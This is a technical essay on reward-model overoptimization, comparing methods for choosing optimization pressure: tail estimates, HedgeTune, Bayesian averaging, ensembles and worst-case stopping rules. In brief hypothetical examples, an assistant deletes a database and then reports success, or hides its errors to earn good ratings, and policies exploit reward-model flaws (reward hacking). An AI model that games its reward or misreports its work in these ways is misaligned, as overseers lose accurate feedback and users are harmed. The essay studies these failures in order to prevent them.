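One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest values by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−a), the result settles near 1/a over a range of k. If it never settles, there is no evidence of a power law. Hsu and colleagues explain that a small k reduces bias by using only the most extreme values, but makes the estimate noisy.

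The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret because the Hill estimate fluctuated over part of the range but stayed near 0.20 elsewhere, which at face value suggests a power law with an exponent of 5. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were probably light-tailed.

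Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the paper also reports an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. (The paper gives 0.026, but its figures imply 0.019.) Keeping only the top 1 in 630,000 outputs would result in the same KL divergence. Heavy tails would allow extreme errors that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. This search found none, though a better one might.

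A light-tailed proxy score does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Since X = U − V, a terrible outcome can produce a huge error while the score stays ordinary. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a customer's database, a true value of −1,000, and the reward model gives its positive report a score of 1. The error is 1,001. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that true value and error could both be heavy-tailed while the proxy is not, but they don't expect this in practice. That seems optimistic for systems that can occasionally do severe damage without it affecting the reward model's score. This case would also be particularly bad because the guarantee that true value can't fall far at low KL depends on true value having a light lower tail.

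*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives further reason for caution about tail estimates. The study used toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index, which measures how heavy a tail is, by 0.28. The data passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. When the analysis uses the top 5% of scores, reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition, and a difference of 0.05 takes 125,600.

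The estimated tail index also depends on the scale of the scores. Zhou's toxicity scores, expressed as probabilities, gave tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail. After a logit transformation, which removes the limits at 0 and 1, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Best-of-n would select the same outputs on either scale because the transformation preserves their ranking.

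### HedgeTune: locating the peak from true scores

If a developer can obtain true scores, there is no need to estimate the tail. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best pressure directly. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs from the reference policy, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1.
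3. Treat n as a continuous number and find the value at which the average of r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ over the ranks is zero, where r(u) is the true score at rank u.
4. Round n to the nearest whole number.

The expression in step 3 is the rate at which expected true value changes with n. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above exp(−1/n), roughly the top 1/n, and negative below. The algorithm therefore searches for the n at which the outputs that would gain probability from a slight increase in n have, on average, no higher true value than those that would lose it.

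In the paper's toy example, the true score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it rises along most of the ranking and falls to zero at the top. Its expected value under best-of-n is 0.19 at n = 1 and 0.27 at n = 100. The condition gives an optimal n of √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, and best-of-12 and best-of-13 both reach the maximum of 0.68.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, with a proxy that they had deliberately reversed among the highest-scoring summaries. They tuned a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n outputs at random but favours those with higher scores. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, this improved the true result by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

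A more realistic test used small proxies trained on up to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model. The proxies were applied to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where true reward peaked and then fell, an ordinary parameter search was enough to find a good setting. Some proxies conflicted with true reward from the start, and for those the best choice was the reference policy.

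That second test used about 10 million true scores, which were available only because a model supplied them. Khalaf and colleagues call the need for true scores a main limitation and suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model to judge instead. HedgeTune would then find the peak of the judge's score, which has the same drawback as fitting β against a gold model. The earlier table suggests that, with 1,000 human labels, the method could locate a peak at n = 10 fairly well, but not one at n = 1,000.

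Gui and colleagues add a useful safeguard by choosing a cap on n with half of the labelled data and checking it on the other half. In tests on public data with 32 responses per prompt, overoptimization was rare and appeared only in code generation. Their measure of the quality of the top-ranked outputs predicted where a cap would help, but only about as well as plain ranking accuracy did.

### Does held-out accuracy predict the result?

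Most developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which takes much less work than measuring a whole curve. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results from reinforcement learning. Above a certain level, scores no longer predicted policy quality, and reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or used different training prompts, and a benchmark score doesn't reflect either mismatch.

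*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Both proxy rewards rose steadily during training, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. The collapsed policy's reward model more often preferred the right answer for a bad reason, such as its formatting (59% of its correct judgements on one benchmark, against 40% for the other model). This is a single pair of models, so it shows that such a divergence can happen but not how often.

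*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between three benchmarks and results after optimization. These correlations are probably very imprecise, because all of them are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked.

A reward model's accuracy can mislead because it averages over easy and hard cases. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot trained to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that watches video. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, so a developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

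Proxy scores measured before training can predict which mistakes will become more common. An outcome becomes more common if its average proxy score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace, which follows from the same exponential weighting as the covariance formula. This comparison gave the right prediction in all nine studies. In a block-stacking task, it predicted which of three layouts the policy would exploit, and in that layout the share of runs that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. The method works when the reference policy already makes the mistake often enough to measure, as in the drawer task, where it opened the wrong drawer in 14% of runs.

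### Raising pressure in steps

A developer can increase pressure a little, label fresh outputs from the new policy, and continue only if true value is still rising, without having to predict the whole curve in advance. Under a KL penalty, the slope of true value is the covariance between V and U under the current policy, so a few hundred labels are often enough to tell whether a little more pressure would help. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which has known probabilities, so the developer faces only ordinary risk for that step.

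In the earlier example with evasive, good and flattering answers, the covariance at λ = 2 is 0.03, so slightly more pressure would still help. At λ = 1 it is −0.37, which 400 labels would easily detect. A developer who halved λ at each step would stop there, with true value 0.01 below the reference policy's, and would avoid the loss of 1.02 at λ = 0.5.

Increasing n in steps would also resolve most of the ambiguity in the running example. At n = 4 the gain is 0.67 if the proxy is sturdy and 0.29 if it is fragile. With 200 labelled winners and 200 labelled outputs from the reference policy, the standard error on the gain is about 0.1, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart. The test does no harm because the gain is positive in both cases. The rules for choosing under ambiguity therefore matter mainly when such labels are unavailable, untrustworthy or too late. If labels are merely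 scarce, the developer can label the outputs whose labels could reduce regret the most.

Real training runs are sometimes gradual enough for this approach. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), true performance on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. Checking every 50 steps would have detected the decline. But in the legal-reasoning run described earlier, accuracy was already falling at the second checkpoint, when the KL had barely changed, so a developer who spaced the checks by KL would have missed the peak.

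Best-of-n offers some protection against a sudden rise in bad outputs, because doubling n can at most double the probability of any output. If a developer labels 1,000 outputs selected by best-of-n and finds no disasters, then with 95% confidence the disaster rate is below about 0.3%, and it will stay below about 0.6% after n doubles. The KL penalty provides no such limit unless proxy scores are bounded, since a small reduction in λ can greatly increase the probability of an output with an extreme score.

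Even a 0.6% risk may be too high. If a disaster lowers true value by 1,000 standard deviations, the expected loss could be as large as 6 standard deviations, more than the best possible gain of 1.25 in the running example. Testing in steps is safest when people can judge outputs before anyone acts on them. An agent that moves money or deletes files may do irreversible damage before people label its outputs.

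Fresh labels also don't help if the evaluators can't see the problem. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, an assistant that hides its errors could receive good ratings at every step, and the measured true value would keep rising as it hid them more often.

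## The Bayesian rule: average over the possible error models

When testing leaves more than one error model plausible, a developer who follows the Bayesian rule gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as labels arrive. The developer then chooses the option with the highest average true value across the models, weighted by these probabilities.

In the running example the gain is αd − βd², so its average over the possible values of β is αd − E[β]d². This peaks at d = α/(2E[β]). If the developer thinks β = 0.2 (sturdy) and β = 0.8 (fragile) are equally likely, E[β] is 0.5 and the best choice is d = 1, or n of about 6. The gain is then 0.8 if the proxy is sturdy and 0.2 if it is fragile. Other probabilities lead to quite different choices:

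| Probability that the proxy is fragile | Best d | n | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.8 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 | 110 | 1.18 | −1.04 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The rule does not guarantee a result at least as good as the reference policy. Whenever the developer thinks the chance of a fragile proxy is less than one in three, the best d exceeds 1.25, and true value falls below the reference policy's if the proxy is fragile. But the rule can also be very cautious. The best d here depends only on the average of β, so an unlikely value of β can largely determine it if that value is large enough. If β has a 99% chance of being 0.2 and a 1% chance of being 50, its average is about 0.7, and the best d is about 0.7 instead of the 2.5 it would be if β were certain to be 0.2.

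Suppose the developer starts from even odds and tests best-of-4, where the true gain is 0.29 if the proxy is fragile and 0.67 if it is not. The test measures a gain of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.1. That result is about 21 times as likely if the proxy is fragile, so by Bayes' rule the probability of fragility rises from 50% to about 95%, and the best n falls to 3. A measured gain of 0.60 would have raised the best n to nearly 1,000. Learning β exactly before choosing n would increase the average gain from 0.50 to 0.78, so a test is worth at most 0.28.

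### Correct the objective, then maximize it

The Bayesian choice is moderate in this example only because the developer can choose nothing except how hard to optimize the raw proxy U. A developer who can re-score individual outputs can do better by computing, for each output, the posterior expectation m = E[V | everything known about that output], and optimizing m instead of U.

If the beliefs behind m are right, optimizing it harder never lowers expected true value. As long as the developer chooses an output using only what they know, its expected true value equals its expected m. Best-of-n picks the output with the highest m among n samples, and the average of that maximum can't fall as n grows. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, also concludes that with well-calibrated beliefs about true value, maximizing the expectation is always optimal and no separate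 limit on optimization is needed.

How much the correction changes depends on the error model. Suppose true value is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and the error is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Then

E[V | U] = U·τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, a score of 3 means an expected true value of 1.5. Every score shrinks by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same and best-of-n picks the same outputs. Under a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ. In this case the correction gives the developer a more accurate forecast, but it produces no policy that the developer couldn't already get by adjusting the optimization strength.

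Some of this carries over to other distributions. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) considers symmetric, single-peaked noise and a symmetric prior whose tails are no heavier than exponential. Under the paper's definition of precision, a less precise signal then always leaves the posterior expectation closer to the prior mean.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage changes the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which every option is worth 0 and the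 estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

The effect is smaller when the options really differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, a simulation error that Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixed.)

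The general proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's gap averages zero, so the winner's gap averages at least zero.

Even unbiased estimates need correcting. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the developer knows the estimate and not the true value, so they need the average true value for a given estimate. Smith and Winkler correct the estimates by ranking the options by this average, the posterior expectation.

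Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Output A scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Output B scores 3, with an error standard deviation of 2, perhaps because it is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The shrinkage factors are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the expected true values are 1.6 and 0.6, and A is the better choice.

Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get the probabilities. For ordinary outputs, the scores themselves can help. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's paper, describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but someone has added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to each label, so they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but the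 box labelled 50 holds the most coins.

A player can infer most of this from the labels. The dice add a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes. The shrinkage factor is then 0.07. The noisy labels average 48.6, so the expected content of the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4, and the accurate box is slightly better. With a reward model, this method needs an independent estimate of the noise, and it gives no information about the tail of the error.

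The curse also gets harder to avoid as the number of options grows. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) bounds the loss from maximizing an estimate by the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so one badly overrated option can cause a large loss.

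### When a middling score is best

If the true value is normally distributed and the error has a heavy tail, the corrected objective can be higher for a moderate score than for an extreme one. The table uses the normal and power-law errors from the earlier numerical comparison.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
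| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

If the error follows a power law, real quality probably accounts for a good part of a score of 3, but almost certainly not of a score of 10.

Keeping the outputs with the highest raw scores gave an average true value of at most 1.40 in that comparison. A developer who ranks by expected true value instead favors outputs that score near 3, and their average true value approaches about 1.5 as n grows. Drawing more samples does no harm under this ranking, because it only makes such outputs easier to find.

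*AISC team report* gives similar examples. In one, the error is normal but its standard deviation varies randomly between options, and expected true value peaks at modest scores, then falls towards the prior mean. In another, errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases. In a simpler version of this second example, true value is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and the error is exactly −1, 0 or 1. A score of 0.4 then means a true value of 0.4, but a score of 0.6 means a true value of −0.4. Re-scoring each option by its expected true value accounts for these rises and falls, which can't be done by only changing how hard we optimize the original score.

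Re-scoring requires an error model for individual outputs, including those with extreme scores. If a developer knows only how average true value changes with the dial, as in the running example, the best they can do is limit the pressure.

### Can it be right to maximize a proxy?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some apparent examples of Goodhart's law are optimal behaviour. In one example, a robot can stand on a left or a right square, and its true objective gives 1 point either for each turn on the left or for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left objective and cannot learn more. Staying on the left forever then has the highest expected value, 0.501 points per turn, even though it earns nothing if the right objective is the true one. Splitting the time equally would earn an average of 0.5 points per turn.

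Even someone who favours the second objective could accept this policy in advance if the two objectives were equally likely to end up as the more probable one. Armstrong concludes that our fear of Goodhart's law comes from things we know about our values that the example leaves out.

If returns diminish, so that each extra turn on a square is worth less than the last, the robot should divide its time. Its choice also depends on how well the objectives can be satisfied together. An option worth 0.7 under one objective and 0.5 under the other averages about 0.6, so the robot would choose this compromise. But it would also choose an option worth 1.5 under the first objective and −0.1 under the second, which averages about 0.7, at the second objective's expense. The argument also fails if the true objective starts with an unfairly low probability, for example because the prior favours simple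 objectives and human values are complicated. And the objectives need comparable scales, or the robot will favour whichever has the biggest numbers.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong extends the argument to cautious rules, such as maximizing the lowest value across the possible objectives. Anyone with a good reason to expect such a rule to work can build that reason into the average and weigh it against other gains. Suppose one of a million variables is essential but nobody knows which. Averaging weights the disaster that could follow from damaging one variable by its one-in-a-million probability, while the lowest-value rule treats the disaster as certain.

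Armstrong accepts that averaging fails if every candidate objective omits something important. An AI that optimizes only for economic output and human survival has no reason to protect happiness, however it weights them.

Abram Demski focuses on this problem in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A weighted average of somewhat wrong objectives is usually another somewhat wrong objective. It may withstand more optimization pressure than any one of them, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited pressure. Strong guarantees for Bayesian methods usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses. If it isn't, a developer could repeatedly see outputs fall short of the forecast, and updating might never remove the bias. *AISC team report* likewise warns that an estimated posterior expectation is itself a proxy, so maximizing it can reintroduce Goodhart's law.

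Including the true objective in the prior may not be enough either. Suppose it has a weight of 10%, and a plan adds 1 under every other objective but subtracts 5 under the true one. The average rises by 0.4, so the Bayesian rule favours the plan. If every objective ranges from 0 to 1, the true objective can end up at 0 whenever its weight is below one half.

Armstrong replies that this worst case assumes true value is roughly proportional to resources. If the true objective falls steeply when something essential is lost, and the prior reflects this, optimizing the average will protect it. Demski adds that plausible objectives tend to agree with one another because they have to fit the same data. This makes it harder to satisfy most of them while ruining one, but he doubts that it is enough. The two largely agree on the mathematics but differ on how close a prior that someone can write down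 would come to the ideal one. Neither offers a way to measure that.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can approximate an average over error models by training several reward models and optimizing the mean of their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who derived the covariance formula, also proved a convergence theorem for such ensembles. It assumes that training draws reward models independently from a fixed distribution and that all scores are bounded. As the number of models k grows, the true value of the policy optimized against their mean approaches that of the policy optimized against the average of all the models training could produce. The gap shrinks like 1/√k. If the models' errors average to zero for every output, the limit is the true value the developer would get by optimizing true value directly with the same λ.

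The guarantee is weak under strong optimization pressure (small λ) because its bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest absolute score. For scores between −1 and 1, this is about 7 at λ = 1 but about 5 billion at λ = 0.1.

The more serious problem is that ensemble members often share errors, which averaging can't remove. The theorem still applies in that case, but the policy converges to the one that the shared bias favours. Using the earlier formula for normal errors, we can calculate the gain in true value per unit of d when true value and each member's error have a variance of 1:

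| Members | Gain per unit of d, no shared error | Gain per unit of d, half of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 | 1.15 |

If an ensemble's members share half of their error variance, ten of them provide nearly all the available benefit, which is modest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the theorem to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues observed in 2023, when ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. In those experiments, some ways of combining the members also worked better than others.

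One alternative to the mean is to use each output's lowest score. If the members are equally reliable on every output and their errors are independent, the mean is better. With ten members whose errors have a variance of 1, the error in the mean has a variance of 0.10, while the error in the lowest score has a variance of 0.34. (The lowest score is also too low on average, but by the same amount for every output, so this doesn't affect the ranking.)

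Using the lowest score can work better than using the mean when the members disagree much more about some outputs than others. Suppose three reward models score answer A at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B at 5, 3 and −1. B has the higher mean, 2.3 to 2.0, but A has the higher minimum. If the scores are independent noisy measurements of a true value with prior mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayesian choice is also A. B's mean score has an error variance of about 3.1, so its expected true value shrinks to about 0.6, while A's stays near 2.0. In this example, using the lowest score roughly imitates that shrinkage, which a plain mean omits.

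But if each of the three scores is equally likely to be the true value, given everything the developer knows, their mean is already the posterior expectation and B is the better choice. Real ensembles fit neither description exactly, because training runs differ due to random initialization and data order as well as real uncertainty about what people want.

A third approach is to penalize disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, Banerjee and colleagues also trained a second set of 80 policies, weighting each output's KL penalty by the variance of its ten scores. This cut the share of policies that ended up below the reference policy from 29% to 5%. The average true reward was 0.34 with the weighting and 0.31 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The variance across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012.

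Six further tests used Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with other language models providing a range of plausible scores for each output. The risk of ending up below the reference policy fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the weakest. The test design favoured the method. The researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of each range and drew the training scores at random from within it, so the errors were independent and averaged zero, with no shared bias that the ensemble could fail to detect.

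Average true reward was statistically indistinguishable between the two methods in all seven comparisons. On this evidence, a developer who cares only about average true reward would have little reason to prefer the variance weighting. It benefits a developer who especially wants to avoid making the model worse than it was before optimization.

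## The worst-case rule: protect against the least favourable true objective

The Bayesian rule requires probabilities for the error models, and following it may mean accepting a real chance of making the model worse. A developer who can't justify those probabilities, or doesn't want to take that chance, can instead use the worst-case rule, which picks the pressure with the highest guaranteed true value over the ambiguity set.

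The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald assumed that the decision maker knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to a given class. A minimax decision minimizes the largest expected loss over that class, which is the worst-case rule when loss is the negative of true value. Wald also described the problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the distribution. According to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews, Wald's first paper on the theory already contained this rule and the idea of a least favourable prior.

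### The running example

In the running example, where the gain is d − βd², the fragile proxy (β = 0.8) gains less than the sturdy one (β = 0.2) at every d above zero. The developer therefore chooses d as if the proxy were certainly fragile, which gives d = 0.625, or n of about 3. The gain is 0.31 if the proxy is fragile and 0.55 if it is sturdy.

The sturdy proxy does not affect this choice. If its β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best possible gain would double to 2.5, but the developer would still stop at n = 3. A worse model, however, can determine the choice by itself. Best-of-2 already does harm if β is above about 2.3, so a developer who can't rule out β = 50 would not optimize at all.

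In return, the developer gets a guarantee that the Bayesian rule doesn't offer. If the set contains the right error model, the worst-case choice never has a lower expected true value than the reference policy, because not optimizing gives zero gain under every error model.

Maximizing the average gain under the least favourable prior leads to the same choice. A Bayesian developer's best average gain here is 1/(4E[β]), which is lowest when they are certain that the proxy is fragile. In other cases, the least favourable prior can give weight to both possibilities. Suppose we replace the sturdy proxy with one that gains little at first but lasts, with a gain of 0.5d − 0.05d². Both proxies then gain 0.31 at d = 0.67. Less pressure would reduce the gain from the lasting proxy, and more would reduce the gain from the fragile one, so this is the worst-case choice. The least favourable prior gives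 the lasting proxy a probability of 13% and the fragile one 87%.

### An angle between proxy and true reward

In practice, ambiguity sets usually contain infinitely many possible true objectives. To apply the rule, a developer has to describe the set with a measurable quantity and find its least favourable member. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues do this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for agents that move through a finite number of states and choose an action in each. Their ambiguity set contains every true reward function within a given angle θ of the proxy.

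To define this angle, we describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If we write the list as a vector η and the rewards as a vector R, the policy's expected total reward is η·R. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward function gives a direction in which total reward rises fastest. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. θ is the angle between the proxy's and the true reward's directions, ignoring any part of the rewards that adds the same total under every policy. If θ is zero, both reward functions rank all policies identically.

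This picture explains why true reward can rise and then fall. Training that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises true reward as long as θ is below 90°. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and true reward falls if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's.

Suppose the next training step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The least favourable true reward is a further θ away, at φ + θ from the step. It falls if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the step's proxy gain divided by the gain from an unobstructed step of the same length. Training should stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

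For example, if the true reward is within 30° of the proxy, the threshold is sin 30°, or 0.5. A step at 50° to the proxy has a ratio of 0.64 and is safe, because the least favourable true reward is 80° from the step and still rises. A step at 70° has a ratio of 0.34. The least favourable true reward is 100° from that step and would fall, so the developer stops before taking it.

Under steepest ascent, the ratio can only decrease as training continues, so every step before the stopping point raises every candidate true reward, and every later step lowers at least one. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that this is the best stopping point on the training path by the worst-case rule. If we measure gains from the starting policy, their conclusion is right when the stop comes at the first change of direction. After several changes, a step can lower one candidate while the one with the smallest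 gain is still rising, so the developer may stop too early. In both cases, training up to the stopping point is guaranteed not to lower the true reward.

The paper also finds the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not only those on one training path. This policy maximizes the distance moved in the proxy's direction minus tan θ times the distance moved sideways. With θ = 30°, each unit of sideways movement has to come with at least 0.58 units of progress on the proxy.

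### What early stopping cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small simulated problems, such as grids with up to 14 × 14 squares and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew true rewards at random and constructed ten proxies for each, at increasing distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. With early stopping it never fell, although numerical problems left 320 results missing. They set the stopping threshold using the actual angle between proxy and true reward, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

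With this protection, the average loss of true reward compared with training to the end ranged from 10% in the randomly generated problems to 44% in a task where the agent had to avoid falling off a cliff. Weighted by the number of runs, the average loss was about 26%. In the randomly generated problems, the median loss was only about 0.1%, but some runs lost everything they could have gained.

Even when true reward did drop, early stopping often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fit a line to these runs, which predicts a net gain from early stopping only if the drop is larger than about 21% of the full range of true reward. The fit is loose, but it suggests that small declines are not worth preventing this way. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

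A developer can lose less true reward by collecting more feedback at the stopping point. Better feedback gives a new proxy with a smaller angle, and training can continue until the condition fails again. The paper proves that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if feedback eventually reduces the angle to zero, but it doesn't test the procedure.

### A known correlation

Occupancy measures are hard to compute for large systems, and few developers would know what angle to assume. The correlation between proxy and true value under the reference policy is easier to estimate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r, where r > 0. For an agent, they calculate it over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward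 than the reference policy does.

Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the average proxy score minus σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the weight w, the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability. Like the Rényi divergence described earlier, χ² penalizes large weights more severely than KL does. The penalty is zero if r = 1 and largest when the proxy is nearly uninformative.

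This objective is, up to scaling, a lower bound on the improvement in true value, but not the highest possible one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact minimum over all true objectives with correlation r. It uses Lagrange multipliers, but the same formula has a shorter derivation. Let Z be the proxy and V the true value, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy.

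1. Write V = rZ + √(1 − r²)·Y, where Y has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with Z. The developer knows everything here except Y.
2. The gain in true value is E[wV] = r·g + √(1 − r²)·E[wY], where g = E[wZ] is the gain in proxy score.
3. Split the weight in the same way, as w = 1 + gZ + S. The remainder S is uncorrelated with Z and has variance χ² − g².
4. Y is uncorrelated with the first two parts of the weight, so only S matters. E[wY] is lowest when Y is proportional to −S, and it then equals −√(χ² − g²).

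The guaranteed gain is therefore

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

and Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize it. They call this max-min optimization.

The guaranteed gain is positive exactly when g/√χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). The ORPO objective is positive under the same condition, so both methods identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, though they can rank those policies differently. This condition has the same geometry as the stopping rule. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so with r = cos θ, √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and g/√χ² corresponds to cos φ. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°.

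### How much pressure a correlation justifies

Suppose proxy scores are standard normal and the policy weights outputs by exp(tZ), as under a KL penalty with t = 1/λ. The average proxy score rises by t, the KL divergence is t²/2 and χ² is exp(t²) − 1. The guaranteed gain is then

rt − √(1 − r²)·√(exp(t²) − 1 − t²)

The first term grows steadily, but the second eventually grows exponentially. With r = 0.7, the guaranteed gain peaks at t = 0.61 (only 0.19 nats), falls back to zero by about 0.6 nats, and is negative beyond that.

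The table compares exponential weighting with best-of-n, for which χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The last column shows the highest guaranteed gain any policy can achieve.

| r | Best t | KL (nats) | Guaranteed gain | Best n | KL (nats) | Guaranteed gain | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
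| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With exponential weighting, optimizing by more than about half a nat is never justified in these cases. Best-of-n does better because it limits how much more likely any output can become. The best policy gives zero weight to outputs below some proxy score and increases the weight linearly above it. With r = 0.7, it drops roughly the 24% of outputs with the lowest proxy scores.

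For exponential weighting with r = 0.7 and t = 0.61, the least favourable true objective agrees fairly well with the proxy on ordinary outputs but falls far below it on rare, high-scoring ones. An output with a proxy score of 1 has a true value of 0.9. At a score of 2 the true value is −0.1, at 3 it is −3.9, and at 4 it is −12.7.

### Tests in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO in five settings. Three were simulations in which an agent merges vehicles into traffic, sets lockdown policy in a pandemic, or doses insulin. The fourth was a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes and whose proxy reward gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

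All values below use a scale on which the reference policy averages zero. The worst case is the lowest average that any true reward with the stated correlation could give.

| Setting | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
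| Insulin | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −28 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.10 |

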